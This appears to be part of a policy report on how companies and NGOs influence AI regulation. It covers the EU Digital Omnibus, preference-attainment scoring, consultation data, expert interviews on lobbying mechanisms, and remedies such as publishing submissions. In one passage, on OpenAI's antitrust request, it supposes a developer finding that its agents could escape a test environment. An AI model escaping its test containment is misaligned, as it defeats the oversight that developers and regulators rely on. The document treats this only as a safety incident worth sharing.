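A quicker method is to compare submissions with the final wording. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl did this for the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's November 2025 proposal to loosen the AI Act and data protection rules. They compared the proposal article by article with industry's demands and concluded that large technology companies had shaped it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2026).

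A close match between a lobbying submission and the official text can have another explanation. LobbyControl itself notes that Mario Draghi had singled out the AI Act and data protection for deregulation in his September 2024 report on European competitiveness. The Commission could have taken the idea from him, though industry may have influenced him too. A match is most persuasive as evidence of lobbying influence when an unusual phrase or drafting mistake from the submission reappears in the official text.

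Preference attainment puts a number on how close the result came to what each organisation wanted:

> Preference attainment = 1 − |outcome − preferred position| / length of the scale

A score of 1 means the organisation got exactly what it wanted, and 0 means the result was as far from its wishes as the scale allows. For example, a scale from 0 to 10 could measure how far a treaty covers private companies, where 0 exempts them and 10 gives them the same duties as public bodies. The adopted treaty might be at 4 on this scale, when it would have been at 2 without a campaign by NGOs.

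| | Preferred position | Score for the adopted treaty | Score without the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGOs that campaigned | 10 | 1 − 6/10 = 0.4 | 1 − 8/10 = 0.2 |
| Company that lobbied | 2 | 1 − 2/10 = 0.8 | 1 − 0/10 = 1.0 |
| Company that never lobbied | 4 | 1 − 0/10 = 1.0 | 1 − 2/10 = 0.8 |

The company that never lobbied gets a perfect score because it happened to want what governments agreed on. The NGOs have the lowest score, yet only they moved the treaty towards their position. We can see this only from the last column, which shows what would have happened without a campaign, and in real negotiations nobody knows that for certain.

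The scores also depend on the researcher's judgement. If a second researcher placed the same treaty at 6, the NGOs and the company that lobbied would both score 0.6. An organisation that asks for more than it expects to get will also score badly. LobbyControl quotes a paper in which Meta says that the Digital Omnibus "falls significantly short" and asks for a complete overhaul of EU digital law. Meta would therefore get a modest score for the Omnibus, even though campaigners say it largely followed industry's wishes.

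Preference attainment is still useful for comparing many organisations across many laws, when process tracing would take too long. For a single treaty article, process tracing is better, with the other two methods used to check the result.

### What organisations wanted from the AI Act

To calculate preference attainment, researchers need to know what each organisation wanted. Tallberg and colleagues took this from the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI rules, which received 1,216 responses. They removed responses from unidentified respondents, private citizens and organisations outside the EU, which left 505. About 40 percent of these came from business.

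Respondents rated six concerns, such as safety and discrimination, and six possible legal requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). The table shows the average scores that the researchers' statistical model predicts for each group.

| | Concern about AI | Importance of requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
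| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |

Business was less worried than other groups and wanted laxer rules, but it too called the requirements important. On how strict the rules should be, business differed from NGOs by 0.54 points, about 14 percent of the scale, and technology companies did not differ significantly from other businesses. The gap between business and everyone else was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

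The scores probably understate the disagreement. A company risks little by calling human oversight important, and most NGOs scored so close to the maximum that the scale couldn't separate moderate from radical ones. The written comments differed more. A technology association warned that strict liability would have a "chilling effect on innovation", while an NGO that works on behalf of undocumented migrants wanted a trusted outsider to check compliance instead of the company.

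The consultation also took place more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and the study measures preferences rather than influence. Still, it suggests that the later disputes were less about whether to have rules than about who would check compliance and who would pay for failures.

### How companies influence policy, according to 17 interviews

To study industry influence more directly, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with policy experts in government, academia and civil society, most of them in the United States. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI. The final list has 15 mechanisms.

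| Mechanism | Meaning | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting what officials learn | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to people they see as experts or celebrities | 7 |
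| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, dinners, speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Deliberately slowing the process | 1 |

Lobbying registers miss much of what these experts worry about, because their main concern was agenda-setting, which the registers don't record. One expert complained that companies draw attention to the text and images their models produce, so police and military uses get less scrutiny. Another said that companies like to argue about technical details, where they know more than anyone else. Interviewees cited how little OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4, compared with its earlier models, as an example of information management.

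Most interviewees did not think that industry had "captured" American AI policy. The researchers count industry influence as capture only if it leads to a result that harms the public interest, which is hard to judge because the interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation. The interviewees worried more about weak rules than about strict ones designed to keep out competitors, which only three of them discussed.

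The table counts the interviews in which a mechanism was treated as important, and doesn't measure how well the mechanism works. A panel that included developers' staff might have ranked the mechanisms differently. But the study helps explain why spending is a poor guide to influence. A company can spend very little and still set an agenda by publishing a safety policy that officials then use as a model.

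### NGOs in international organisations

The best-known comparative study of NGOs' influence is *NGO Influence in International Organizations* (2018) by Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues. They surveyed more than 400 NGOs active in five international organisations and interviewed officials. They compared four explanations for influence: money and staff, membership of international networks, the ability to mobilise the public, and an exchange in which NGOs supply information that officials need and get access in return. They found the most support for the last explanation.

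This fits several of the AI cases. METR had already developed a method when the British government wanted one, and the Red Cross supplied legal wording that governments in the autonomous weapons talks acknowledged. The main weakness of this evidence is that NGOs largely assessed their own influence, and a group that has spent years supplying information has a motive to believe that someone used it.

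An NGO can have access and still achieve little, as Federica Marconi, a researcher at Italy's Institute of International Affairs, points out in CIVICUS's *Powerful states view AI governance as a tool*. She recommends that civil society also work through national consultations, advisory bodies and official delegations. This is good advice where the drafting is closed to observers.

Daugirdas cites a study in which the strongest predictor of how open an international organisation was to outsiders was how democratic its member states were on average. She adds that authoritarian governments may object less to companies than to campaigners. In 2018 China passed laws to encourage its companies to join international standards bodies. By 2021 it held more than 30 percent of the leadership posts in the technical committees of the UN's telecommunications agency.

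### Whether money decides

POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told it that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Munis reports that in Illinois, OpenAI backed a bill that would have protected developers from liability even if their models caused 100 deaths or a billion dollars of property damage. Anthropic backed an opposing bill that would have made developers publish safety plans and set up a system for reporting incidents. The two companies' combined lobbying budget therefore doesn't show which bill had more support.

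Spending can also be a sign of weakness. Companies spend more when they expect a difficult fight, and the recent increase came as AI faced criticism from both American parties and Congress was considering at least 99 bills on the subject. When a company spends heavily and still loses, the totals don't show whether the money limited its losses or was wasted.

In other cases, companies hardly needed to spend money on lobbying because a government already shared their view, as the United States did on whether the Council of Europe's treaty should cover private companies.

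A broader study, *Interest Group Success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015), had a similar result. It examined 70 proposals for EU laws and found that business was generally less successful than citizen groups. Many of the proposals would have introduced new rules, so business was often defending the status quo against the Commission. The study measured preference attainment, which has the weaknesses already described, but its finding is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the richer side usually wins.

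Campaigns with little money have also succeeded. Six NGOs founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and governments signed a treaty banning the weapons five years later. The campaign had public sympathy, evidence from doctors and mine-clearers, and a government, Canada's, that was willing to go ahead without the major powers. A campaign like this can succeed if it finds willing governments, but not if it depends on one that refuses. A treaty on frontier AI faces that difficulty.

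Money matters in some settings. In 2012 the Gates Foundation was the second-largest contributor to the World Health Organization, after the United States. The foundation earmarked nearly all of its contribution for projects it chose, so it could influence the organisation's priorities without a vote. Developing countries then led the effort to adopt rules on how the organisation deals with companies, foundations and NGOs, according to Daugirdas.

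In AI policy, money probably has the most influence on slow, technical work that few people follow, such as the work of the standards committee for the AI Act. It also buys influence before anyone has proposed a rule, by funding research grants and computing power for universities. Neither kind of spending looks much like lobbying, and researchers who compare lobbying budgets with policy outcomes will usually miss both.

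### When developer support helps and when it narrows a proposal

Developers can tell a government which measures are feasible, and their support makes it harder for ministers to argue that a rule would ruin the industry. Their support can also bring other companies up to the standards of the leading developers, as the Seoul commitments probably did.

Developers' support can also limit what governments ask for. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. Other interviewees thought voluntary policies such as Anthropic's set the agenda for regulation. A developer's proposal therefore deserves more suspicion if it would not change what the developer does.

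Infobae reports that OpenAI discussed its 2026 request for antitrust protection with American officials. The protection would let competitors exchange information without breaking competition law. This would help if one developer discovered that its agents could escape a test environment and wanted to warn the others. But a broad exemption might also let the leading companies agree on prices or on safety standards that suit them. A government could limit the exemption to incidents and test results, and require the companies to send the same information to a regulator. If the companies still supported the exemption with these limits, that would be better evidence that they wanted it for safety.

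Developer support can also narrow the range of dangers that a text covers, and may be one reason why the EU's code and the Paris Call prioritize catastrophic risks. Groups that work on other harms have reason to ask who chose these priorities, especially if they did not take part in the discussions.

### Remedies for unequal access

Publishing every submission is probably the easiest remedy. It lets outsiders compare requests with the final wording, as they now can for the first draft of the Council of Europe's convention. Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study doubted that transparency would be enough to limit industry's influence, and one thought disclosing meetings would help only slightly. Lists of meetings are of little use because they omit what companies asked for. Published submissions are more useful, though a company can still send a mild version for publication and make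 its real request by telephone.

Publishing proposals would help more if the drafters also had to respond to them. When American agencies write regulations, they publish a draft, invite comments and respond to them in the final version. An international secretariat could similarly publish a table listing each proposal, the government that sponsored it, if any, and the reason for accepting or rejecting it. Governments might refuse to be named during a negotiation, but the secretariat could add their names once the text is adopted. The table would also give researchers much of the evidence they need to trace decisions.

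LobbyControl wants a legally binding EU register with penalties for false entries. This would improve the figures, but it would not cover national governments unless they adopted similar rules. LobbyControl also wants a "firewall" to protect decisions on digital rights from technology lobbyists, like the limits EU institutions have accepted on contact with the tobacco industry. A complete firewall would work badly for frontier AI, because regulators can't write useful tests without talking to the people who build the models. Regulators could instead take evidence from developers in recorded sessions and keep developers out of the drafting. Ebner and colleagues also suggest that companies send staff from their model development teams instead of policy representatives, which would make such sessions more informative.

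Funding would help groups that have access but can't afford to use it, such as observers who must pay their own way to Strasbourg. Travel grants are cheap, but a group also needs someone who can follow a technical negotiation for several years, so salaries probably matter more. Wei and colleagues recommend non-industry funding for academics and civil society, as well as access to computing power for researchers. If the funding is public, a government may prefer groups that agree with it. An independent panel could award multi-year grants under published criteria, which would make it harder for the government to punish critics.

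Opening the drafting groups to observers is the most contested remedy. Observers could object before a group deletes a sentence and explain what a change means in practice. But delegates may not want to make concessions in front of them, and may move the bargaining elsewhere. A workable compromise would be to admit observers when a group discusses a new article and again before it adopts the text, let governments bargain privately in between, and publish each new draft with enough time for comments.

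Rules that give observers a place in the drafting are most likely to pass in organisations whose members are mostly democracies. Even there, governments can reverse them, as happened in Strasbourg, where observers lost their place. If the rules had been written down and could be changed only by a formal vote, excluding the observers would at least have been harder, and the vote would have shown which governments wanted it.
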